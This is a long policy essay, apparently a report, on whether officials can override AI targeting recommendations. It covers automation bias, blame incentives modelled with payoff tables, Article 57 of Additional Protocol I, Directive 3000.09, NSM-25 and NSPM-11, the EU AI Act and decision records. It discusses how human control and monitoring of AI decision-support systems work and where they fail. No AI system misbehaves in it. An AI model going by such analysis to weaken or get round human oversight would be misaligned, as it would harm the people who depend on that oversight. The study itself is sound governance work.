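Making people answer for a specific task seems to reduce errors of deference. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer such errors than the others. The experiment used a short laboratory task, and no one's career was at risk. Still, a cell could easily make one named person responsible for establishing what a building is used for and another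 for checking the date of the evidence.

### How unequal blame favours deference

Officials also think about what will happen to them. Suppose an analyst doubts a target and faces the following personal penalties, using invented numbers.

| | The assessment is right | The assessment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst follows it | 0 | 2 |
| The analyst overrides it | 10 | 0 |

An analyst's penalty for following a wrong assessment is only 2, because the software and several colleagues made the same mistake, while the penalty for overriding a correct one is 10, because the analyst alone made the decision that let a launcher escape. A justified override earns no reward, since nobody may ever learn that the suspected target was a bakery.

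If p is the chance that the assessment is wrong, following it costs the analyst 2p on average and overriding it costs 10(1−p). The analyst is better off overriding only if

p > 10 / (10 + 2),

or about 83 per cent. At a 40 per cent chance of error, following costs 0.8 and overriding costs 6, so a self-interested analyst leaves the target on the list. But if a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a lost target, the organisation wants an override whenever the chance of error exceeds about 5 per cent. For every doubt between 5 and 83 per cent, the analyst's interest conflicts with the organisation's.

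The gap widens if mistakes stay hidden. If investigators discover only half of the wrong strikes, the expected penalty for following the machine falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold rises to 91 per cent. The threshold also rises, from the original 83 per cent to 92, if overriding requires extra work that the analyst counts as equal to one unit of penalty.

Real officials care about more than penalties, and many would remove a doubtful target even if they were penalised for it. But an organisation that relies on them to be brave every day will get fewer overrides than it wants.

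### Who takes the blame when the machine fails

The table is based on the assumption that following the machine is fairly safe for the official. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, gives reasons to doubt this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it, and that this protects the technology and its makers.

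Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators believed a valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Elish chose a few cases that fit the argument well, so they show that operators can be blamed for a system's failure, but not how often this happens.

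The Gettysburg case partly fits, because investigators held the captain responsible and the navy relieved him, although investigators also found faults in the ship's systems and in the crew's preparation. They thought the captain could have understood and reduced both problems. The navy didn't simply protect the technology, since The War Zone reports that it spent over $55 million on fixing Aegis. In the Patriot cases, the crew that shot down the Tornado was cleared of negligence, but the officer in the F/A-18 case faced a recommended reprimand, so people who go along with a machine do sometimes get the blame.

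Experiments suggest that people who follow a machine's mistaken advice get less blame than people who contradict a machine and turn out to be wrong. In Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues' *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient, compared with about 73 per cent when AI had flagged it and the radiologist had rejected the warning.

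If those shares stood for penalties, the threshold for overriding would be 73 / (73 + 50), or 59 per cent, which is well below 83 but far above 5. The figure applies poorly to targeting, because the radiologist rejected a warning and a patient suffered, while an analyst who removes a target usually spares someone. Telling the jurors how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient, which is a reason to record a system's known error rate beside each override.

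*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports how 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose treatment had caused harm. When AI recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When AI recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect doctors. Accepting a machine's recommendation to do something ordinary is therefore the safest course for the person deciding, and approving a target from an official list is among the most ordinary targeting decisions.

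*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) comes closest to testing Elish's idea. When a human and a car shared control and both made errors, people blamed the car less than when only the car erred. None of these experiments used military investigators, who know far more about a case than a juror reading a page of text.

### Officials removed after unwelcome assessments

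Analysts also judge the penalties by what has happened to others. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. This contradicted a claim President Trump had used to deport Venezuelans under a 1798 law. In May, about a week after the assessment became public, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

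Gabbard's office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials accused the two of political bias. Democrats in Congress called it retaliation. The timing supports the critics, and the government has published no evidence of bias, but neither fact proves that the motive was retaliation.

In August 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the DIA. Two months earlier, a preliminary DIA report had said that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump insisted they had obliterated it. Officials cited a loss of confidence in Kruse and gave no details. At about the same time, Hegseth dismissed two other senior officers who had nothing to do with the report, so the link between the report and Kruse's removal is less certain than in the first case.

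People wrote both of these assessments, so neither case shows an official being punished for overriding software. The cases still matter because an analyst can't easily tell whether the same thing would happen to them. Contradicting the software now looks more dangerous if superiors like what it has produced. If they dislike it, the pressure is to override it, and people may override a correct warning, as reportedly happened before the strike on Minab.

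### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training on known failures has the best evidence. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not enough. In the study of two-person crews, people trained about automation bias followed wrong advice less often. The training didn't help them notice problems the machine had failed to report, which suggests that analysts also need practice at finding what is missing from a list.

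After 2003, the army taught operators of the Patriot missile system that it could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Yet Hawley found that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests, particularly when events did not go as planned. The courses had not become substantially longer. Crews probably need to train on many unfamiliar cases as well as a few famous ones.

General education about AI is easier to arrange but less certain to work. The survey of 9,000 adults suggests that a little knowledge of AI increases reliance on it, and trained analysts can become overconfident. In 2024, Britain's Alan Turing Institute recommended that officials have the option of a short expert briefing just before high-stakes decisions that rest on AI-enriched intelligence. Such a briefing would at least come when officials need it. Armed forces also use role-playing games and commissioned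 fiction to make officers question their assumptions, but there is little evidence that these methods help officers notice when a real system is misleading them.

Practice without the system should preserve skills. The pilots' results suggest that an analyst would gain more from working out what a building is from raw images and records than from filling in target files by hand. No study has shown how much of this practice an intelligence analyst needs.

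Aviation has the most experience protecting dissenters. Since 1976 NASA has collected more than a million confidential reports of mistakes from pilots, controllers and others, and the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The number of reports shows that protection makes people willing to speak, but it doesn't show that they will contradict a superior while there is still time to act.

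The payoff table also suggests that protecting analysts from penalties would do more than rewarding them. A commander could lower the analyst's threshold from 83 per cent to the organisation's 5 per cent by cutting the penalty for a wrongful override from 10 to 0.1. Doing the same with rewards alone would mean making each justified override worth 198, nearly 20 times the largest penalty in the table. Rewards would also require someone to establish which overrides were justified, which is impossible for many targets.

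Removing the penalty completely would go too far, because analysts could then discard every target that raised the slightest doubt. A better rule would protect anyone who recorded a specific reason and made a reasonable check, whatever the target turned out to be. Rewards could follow the same principle. In *Managing the Unexpected*, a book on organisations that rarely have accidents, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor on an American aircraft carrier who reported losing a tool on the deck. The crew stopped landings and diverted airborne aircraft to bases ashore until they found the tool. The next day, the commander praised the sailor at a ceremony on deck, although the sailor had caused the problem.

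## What law and policy require and prevent

The law of war requires commanders to stop an attack once it is clear that the target is a school. That law predates military AI and applies no matter how the target was chosen. Most of the newer rules on AI cover weapons that fire by themselves and leave out much of the software that officials use.

### The duties to verify and to stop

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions armed forces must take when they attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Armed forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

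The duty to verify falls on planners and commanders. The treaty doesn't specify who has to cancel an attack, and lawyers generally read the duty to cancel as covering crews as well. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that this duty binds only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend an attack. In the warehouse case, that would include the chief of the targeting cell and, until the bomb leaves the aircraft, the pilot, but not the analyst who noticed the refrigerated trailers.

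On the British reading, the duty to cancel has little effect unless somebody has a working way to stop the attack. If a recall message takes forty minutes to get from headquarters to a missile that flies for thirty, nobody has a practical way to cancel the attack after launch, so nobody breaks the rule by letting the missile hit. Article 57 doesn't expressly require a state to build a faster channel, but it does require planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. A force that left out a cheap means of recall would have trouble showing that it had taken those precautions.

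The words "becomes apparent" are also hard to apply, because something can be apparent to one person in a large organisation and to nobody else. One American analyst reportedly recognised the school in Minab in 2019. If only the deciding commander's knowledge counts in law, a force benefits from keeping its analysts' notes in tools that planners can't see. The duty to verify removes most of that benefit, because it is usually feasible for a force to search its own files.

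### How much checking is feasible

Britain defines "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. Those circumstances include how much time reviewers have, so on this reading the duty to verify weakens as software nominates targets faster. For example, twenty reviewers facing 5,000 nominations a day have 2.9 minutes for each, which makes a fifty-minute check of every target impracticable.

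The better reading is that the commander was already planning an attack when accepting the 5,000 nominations, and owed the duty then. Otherwise an armed force could avoid the duty by buying faster software. A committee set up by the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal took a similar view in its 2000 review of NATO's bombing campaign, writing that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. No international court seems to have applied Article 57 to an attack planned with a decision-support system, so the question remains open.

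Software can also make more checking feasible. If a program can compare every target with public business listings in a few minutes, a force that owns the program will find it harder to excuse a strike on a school that appears in those listings.

### The American position and personal liability

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duties to verify and to cancel as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

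The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but doesn't accept every detail of the protocol as customary law. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that a person or building is protected unless the available information indicates a military target. The presumption helps when a planner has no information, but it helps less when the information is wrong. At Minab the target database apparently still listed the school as part of a naval base, so a planner who trusted the entry would have had no reason to apply the presumption.

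An armed force that breaks these rules puts its state in breach of international law, but an individual seldom faces prosecution for an honest mistake. The tribunal's committee also considered the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It thought the aircrew bore no responsibility because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to charge senior leaders who had relied on another agency's information. Both conclusions are fair to those involved, but together they left nobody to answer for the error in court. Software adds another step to this chain of reliance, because the analyst who supplied the information can say that it came from the machine.

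The law can also discourage an override. A soldier who refuses a lawful order commits an offence, and one who knowingly obeys an order to attack civilians may commit a war crime. An officer who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a warehouse holds only food falls between these two cases. That officer may raise the doubt but has no clear right to refuse, so the outcome depends on the armed force's own procedures.

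### Directive 3000.09

In the United States, the best-known of those procedures is Directive 3000.09. The U.S. Department of Defense first issued it in 2012, and the latest public version is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

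There is no agreed definition of "appropriate." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, since the right level depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable because a ship under missile attack and a targeting cell reviewing warehouses need different rules. But it also means that a reviewer given twelve seconds per target can't cite any wording that entitles them to more time.

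The phrase also permits weapons that nobody supervises closely. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass a demanding review.

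For that review, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and three before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again.

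The senior review has wide exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Patriot and Aegis, whose crews shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft, fit that description in their usual role. They could enter service today without the senior review, though the testing rules would still apply.

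The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for keeping the waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of waivers (U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*).

The directive's less famous design rules are the parts that would help most with an override. Operators must get clear feedback on a system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed this, because the software was still in automatic mode. The relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources behind a weapon, and the heads of the military departments must certify that operators have had the right training.

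Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, the situation can change between the operator's decision and the attack. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation or the operator has to choose targets again.

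### Whether targeting software counts as a weapon

The directive doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", which Rosen and Anderson-Samways read as excluding decision-support systems. If they are right, the Pentagon can replace the language model inside Maven without asking the senior officials who would have to approve a new autonomous drone.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the distinction no longer makes sense. It calls for regulators to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security argues more modestly for stating where such software falls, including AI agents that plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

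The directive's text arguably already covers some of this software. Its glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to use software to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and put selected targets in order. Maven does all of these things. But it serves many weapons without being part of any of them, so the narrow reading seems more natural. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing its view, but it has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

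If Maven were reclassified as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would still be exempt from the senior review, but it would have to undergo realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, use data sources that staff can audit, and have certified operators. This is a smaller change than either side tends to assume. Those requirements would do more to help an analyst find out why a warehouse is on the target list than approval from three senior officials in Washington would.

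A broad definition could also include weather forecasts, maps and fuel calculators, because they all contribute to a strike. The Pentagon would then have to test all of these as rigorously as weapons or quietly ignore the rule. Limiting the definition to software that nominates, identifies or ranks targets would avoid most of this problem.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

For about nineteen months, decision-support systems had their own rules. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, directed agencies to use powerful AI "with appropriate safeguards", and a companion framework set out those safeguards. Among other things, the framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, and from circulating intelligence based solely on AI output without adequate warnings to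 readers.

For other uses that could do serious harm, the framework set minimum practices, including tests in realistic conditions, an independent evaluation and measures against automation bias. Agencies also had to make specific people accountable for decisions based on AI and keep a process for escalating hard cases. These practices provide much of what officials need to override an automated assessment. But an agency's chief AI officer could waive them if they would seriously impede critical operations, and there is little public evidence of how agencies applied them.

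On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced these policies with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly covers the framework, including the nuclear ban described earlier.

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it rules out | A list including untested casualty estimates and unlabelled AI intelligence reports | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
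| Testing | Realistic tests and independent evaluation before high-impact use | Security and performance tests, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Human role | Oversight, named accountability and a route for hard cases | Systems must be "controllable" |
| Over-reliance on AI | Agencies must act against it | Not mentioned, but staff are to learn AI's limitations |
| Exceptions | Waivers by an agency's chief AI officer | Detailed rules left to later documents |

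NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could include overriding an assessment, switching off a model or correcting a database. But the definition describes a property of the system, and a targeting cell could have software with a pause function without giving any analyst the time or permission to use it.

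The memorandum's clause on responsibility is narrow. Under it, "Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations", and the obligations listed just before concern free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Military law already holds a commander responsible for striking the wrong building, and the clause adds nothing to that. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court.

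### Supporters, critics and the September deadline

The White House justifies the change by arguing that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded their own systems with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, also told NOTUS that any detailed policy will be out of date within six months. Rounds is right that a rule written around one kind of model may not fit the next, but the minimum practices of 2024 didn't depend on the model. A realistic test and a route for hard cases would be just as useful for next year's software.

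Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. EPIC, a privacy group, is harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. That may prove right, but much depends on the documents that NSPM-11 ordered others to write. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* highlights two of them, a joint strategy on AI risk and a set of standard testing methods, both due within 120 days.

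Two other documents matter more for overrides. Within 90 days, by 3 September, the Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09, and a separate group of officials had to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems.

By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued a revised directive. It isn't clear whether the governance policy exists, and if it does, agencies may be withholding it. The public therefore can't tell what either document requires on overrides, and the 2023 directive remains the latest public text.

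The governance policy could restore much of what NSPM-11 removed. The memorandum calls for the policy's drafters to follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", and the White House budget office's 2025 guidance for those agencies requires human oversight, a way to intervene and trained operators for high-impact AI. An analyst will have about as much formal support as under the 2024 framework if the drafters copy those requirements, but almost none if they decide that the requirements are not "appropriate" for targeting.

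The short deadline drew criticism. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked whether anyone had analysed how the changes might endanger American troops. His first question was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases that begin with targeting recommendations from software. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS reported on the letter about a week after he sent it.

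Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision and later studied automation bias in West Point cadets, was less worried. He told NOTUS that armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons and that the existing directive could adapt to new technology. That incentive is stronger for a missile that might hit the forces that fired it than for a target list whose mistakes may never come to light. Horowitz still thought it would be useful for Congress to write human judgement over the use of force into law.

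### The defence bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and specify some of what the phrase requires, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The systems the bill covers would have to let people supervise them, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control. They would also have to supply monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind each target. The bill would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

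The bill would reach further than the directive in one important respect. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, which would apply to target lists as well as weapons. NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't describe that judgement. Liang's account suggests that the bill describes the machine in some detail, but not what the person using it must do. A cell could have every required control on its screens and still give its analysts only twelve seconds per target.

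The bill would have the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses, and assess whether AI is eroding soldiers' skills. It would put the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in charge of showing that systems work against a capable enemy. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might have to judge more systems with far fewer people.

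The House committee's version is much shorter. It would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but would let the Pentagon decide how to address them. The rules could then be revised faster as technology changes, but Congress would be relying on the department whose conduct prompted the bills.

In late October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress) and *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) both described the safeguards as still under discussion. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

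### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI suppliers can also limit how armed forces use their models. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including labelling the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic contested the label in court, and the Pentagon has since moved to other companies' models.

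Anthropic's supporters can argue that a company knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does and shouldn't have to sell the model for work it can't do reliably. The Pentagon answers that elected governments and the laws they pass should decide how armed forces fight, and that a private company has no mandate to add its own rules. Both arguments have merit. A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the customer can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did here.

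A supplier's refusal rules out a whole category of use before anyone has picked a target, while an official overrides a single assessment because of something specific, such as a new photograph or a changed lease. Anthropic's restrictions didn't stop the Pentagon from using Claude to help with targeting in Iran, where people still made the final decisions. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of the company's terms, those terms would not have removed the Minab school from the target list.

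NSPM-11 now addresses the risk that a supplier might pull out during an operation. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that forces depend on. A company also may not materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. (The wording does not make it entirely clear whether a company could also disable a system with government approval.) Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

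By requiring approval for model updates, this rule gives a cell the chance to test its reviewers again before a new version is used. If a supplier could update a model overnight, the cell would know little about how its reviewers handle the new version, because the errors it planted last month tested them only on the old one.

The rule could also delay the correction of a serious fault. Suppose an engineer at the supplier discovers at two in the morning that a model has begun to label refrigerated lorries as missile transporters. The supplier can't withdraw the model on its own, so it has to reach an official who can. Officials remain free to suspend their own systems, but that helps only if someone with the authority can be reached at that hour. An agency would do well to name that person in the contract.

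### What contracts would have to give reviewers

A contractual right to "any lawful use" allows an armed force to run a model, but the contract has to secure several other things before an analyst can find out why the model put a warehouse on the list.

| Analyst's question | What the supplier has to provide |
|---|---|
| Which evidence led to this nomination? | Links to the original images and reports |
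| Has the model changed since our last test? | A version number on each result and notice of every update |
| How often is it wrong about buildings like this? | Its test results, and permission for the unit to run its own tests |
| Would the same data give the same result today? | Access to the old version for a rerun |

The detailed terms of the Maven contracts are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of these the system's users have. NSPM-11 requires testing and controllability but doesn't mention this kind of access. The directive's rule on auditable data sources would help if it applied to targeting software, as would the Senate bill's rule on target records if the bill passed.

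Suppliers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, since full access to a model could expose trade secrets or help an enemy learn how to deceive it. But analysts seldom need to see the model's inner workings. They could settle many doubts with a dated photograph and a version number, which reveal little.

### The European Union's oversight rule and its exemption

The European Union has a more explicit rule on overrides than the United States, but it doesn't apply to armed forces. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary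 competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions deal with both formal authority and the capacity to use it. But they don't set a minimum time per decision, and a provider can comply by building a good override button even if a busy office never uses it.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs it. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the exemption was probably unavoidable. A French or German targeting cell therefore has to follow Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and its own country's rules, but not the AI Act's human oversight requirements in Article 14.

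Whether the Act applies depends on what people use the software for. If a police force adopts a program that an army uses to rank suspects, the police must comply even though the army doesn't. The Act lists border control among its high-risk areas, so software that scores travellers for risk can fall under the full set of rules. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive the requirement for a second person in policing and border work where it would be disproportionate.

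Border agencies also have time to prepare. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most of them until late 2027. Some large existing border databases need not comply until the end of 2030.

### British defence policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence covers decision-support systems directly, because its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets principles for all military AI. One requires people to understand an AI system and its outputs well enough for their role. Another requires clear human responsibility, with "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". Weapons that select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as vague as the American one.

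In November 2024 the ministry turned these principles into instructions in a rulebook called *Dependable AI in Defence*. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams must assess a system's risks throughout its life. A British analyst who receives a target list with no sources attached could therefore complain that it breaks the policy, and should have a specific officer to complain to.

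The ministry can waive or rewrite its own policy, and no outside body enforces it. The policy's main advantage over Directive 3000.09 is its broader scope, which covers both the software that proposes a warehouse as a target and the missile that hits it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban. A 2023 UN policy paper called for a binding agreement by 2026. Governments did not reach one, partly because they still disagree about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, as Just Security explains.

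A group of government experts has met under the convention since 2016 and was still discussing its draft text, including the definitions, in 2025. In July 2026 Just Security called the progress modest. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty.

Decision-support systems are mostly outside the talks. The draft definitions have focused on weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention, and a program that produces a list for an analyst doesn't do that. Some delegations have raised such software, and the experts could still add a clause about it. But a wider scope would give states that dislike binding rules another reason to object, and because the talks require consensus, a single objection can block the whole text.

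## Records, redress and outside oversight

To tell whether officials followed any of these rules, a court or an inspector has to know what the officials saw and what they decided.

### What a decision record needs

If nobody had stopped the strike on the hypothetical warehouse and the bomb had destroyed a store of frozen fish, an investigator would want to know whether the software misread good data, the data was out of date, or the analyst overlooked a warning on the screen. Without a record, nobody could tell whether the remedy was a better model, a corrected database or more training.

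| What to record | In the warehouse case | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The version in use that day | Which other nominations may have the same fault |
| Input data as it stood that day | An old database entry, four lorry sightings and a seven-month-old image | Whether the data or the model was at fault |
| Output | Ranked 12th of 60, with 91 per cent confidence | What the software recommended |
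| What the screen showed, and for how long | The score and the image's date, open for 40 seconds | Whether the analyst had a fair chance to notice the problem |
| Decision, with a name and a time | Approved at ten past four | Whom to ask, and what they could have known by then |
| Reason | "Lorries match those at the drone factory" | Whether the analyst checked anything outside the software |
| Correction | The date someone changed the entry, if anyone did | Whether the same mistake can happen again |

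The input data is the hardest part to preserve because databases change. If someone corrects the warehouse's entry after the strike and the system keeps only the current version, the investigator will find an accurate entry and no sign of the error. The system therefore has to save a copy of the entry as it was when the assessment was made, or keep a history of every change.

The time a file stayed open is useful evidence of whether an analyst read it, but it is easy to misinterpret. A file open for two seconds almost certainly went unread, but one open for twenty minutes may have been left on screen while the analyst was away.

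Officials need to record their approvals in the same way as their overrides. The passive reviewers in the earlier example approved 90 of 100 wrong nominations without challenge, and a log of overrides alone would contain none of those 90.

Canada's border agency uses software to match air passengers with patterns linked to smuggling or terrorism, and officers decide whom to examine on arrival. In the early 2020s, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which reviews the country's security work, had access to the files but found that the border agency had not documented these choices well enough for anyone to verify that they were all lawful.

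The EU's AI Act is more specific about systems that match faces in a crowd to a watchlist. They must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. The log doesn't have to include those people's reasons, and the Act's military exemption applies here too.

### Who has to give reasons

If analysts have to explain only their departures from the software's assessment, approving the warehouse takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form. When the form takes five minutes and sixty files are waiting, an analyst has a reason to approve a doubtful one. This adds to the existing pressure to follow the software, because analysts are blamed more for a mistake made by overriding it than for one made by following it.

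Requiring officials to write down a reason for an override has some merit because it discourages them from acting on hunches. But when a wrong strike is much worse than a lost target, even a small doubt justifies an override, and officials are most likely to drop small doubts to avoid the paperwork.

A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a scoring tool rated as low or moderate risk, and judges had to give a reason only when they departed from it. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their decisions at first but gradually returned to their old habits. A brief reason was enough, so the requirement may have taken too little effort to make a difference. The law also made several other changes, so it is hard to isolate the effect of requiring reasons.

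The next table compares four rules for a cell of twenty reviewers who handle 1,000 nominations in a twelve-hour shift and override 20 of them.

| Rule | Writing time per approval | Writing time per override | Share of the cell's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for overrides only | None | 5 minutes | 0.7% |
| Full reasons for everything | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 35% |
| Short reasons for everything | 1 minute | 1 minute | 7% |
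| Full reasons for overrides and a random 5% of approvals | 15 seconds on average | 5 minutes | 2.4% |

Full reasons for everything would take up a third of the shift, which no commander would accept. The random sample takes little time and gives auditors some approvals to compare with the overrides, but on average an override still takes 20 times as much writing as an approval. Short reasons for everything remove that difference and take a manageable amount of time. A minute is long enough to name one fact that someone else can check, such as the date of an image or the name on a lease. Nobody appears to have compared these rules in a real targeting cell, so the case for equal treatment depends on the incentives rather than measured results.

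### Why travellers can force a second look

Records do little good if nobody has a motive to review them, and an analyst's superiors may prefer not to look at an awkward file. A traveller whom software has confused with a terrorist suspect will keep complaining because they want to fly, and can often prove the mistake with a birth certificate. But a family living next to a suspected missile store can't object to a target list they have never seen.

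Campaign groups can also apply pressure, and sometimes this changes a whole system rather than the single case an official's override would affect. Britain's Home Office used a tool that rated visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged it in court, and in August 2020, before judges had heard the case, the Home Office agreed to stop using it.

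### The EU ruling on passenger records

Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, with the itinerary, contact details, payment method, baggage and any general remarks. Under a 2016 EU directive, they send these records to a national unit that compares them with police databases and patterns set in advance.

In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the law. Belgium lets associations bring such challenges without involving an affected person, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains. This is valuable because passengers may never find out why police took an interest in them. Belgium's Constitutional Court then referred ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

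The directive already said that a person must individually review any automated match, according to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the judges upheld the directive but made that review much more demanding:

- States must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound.
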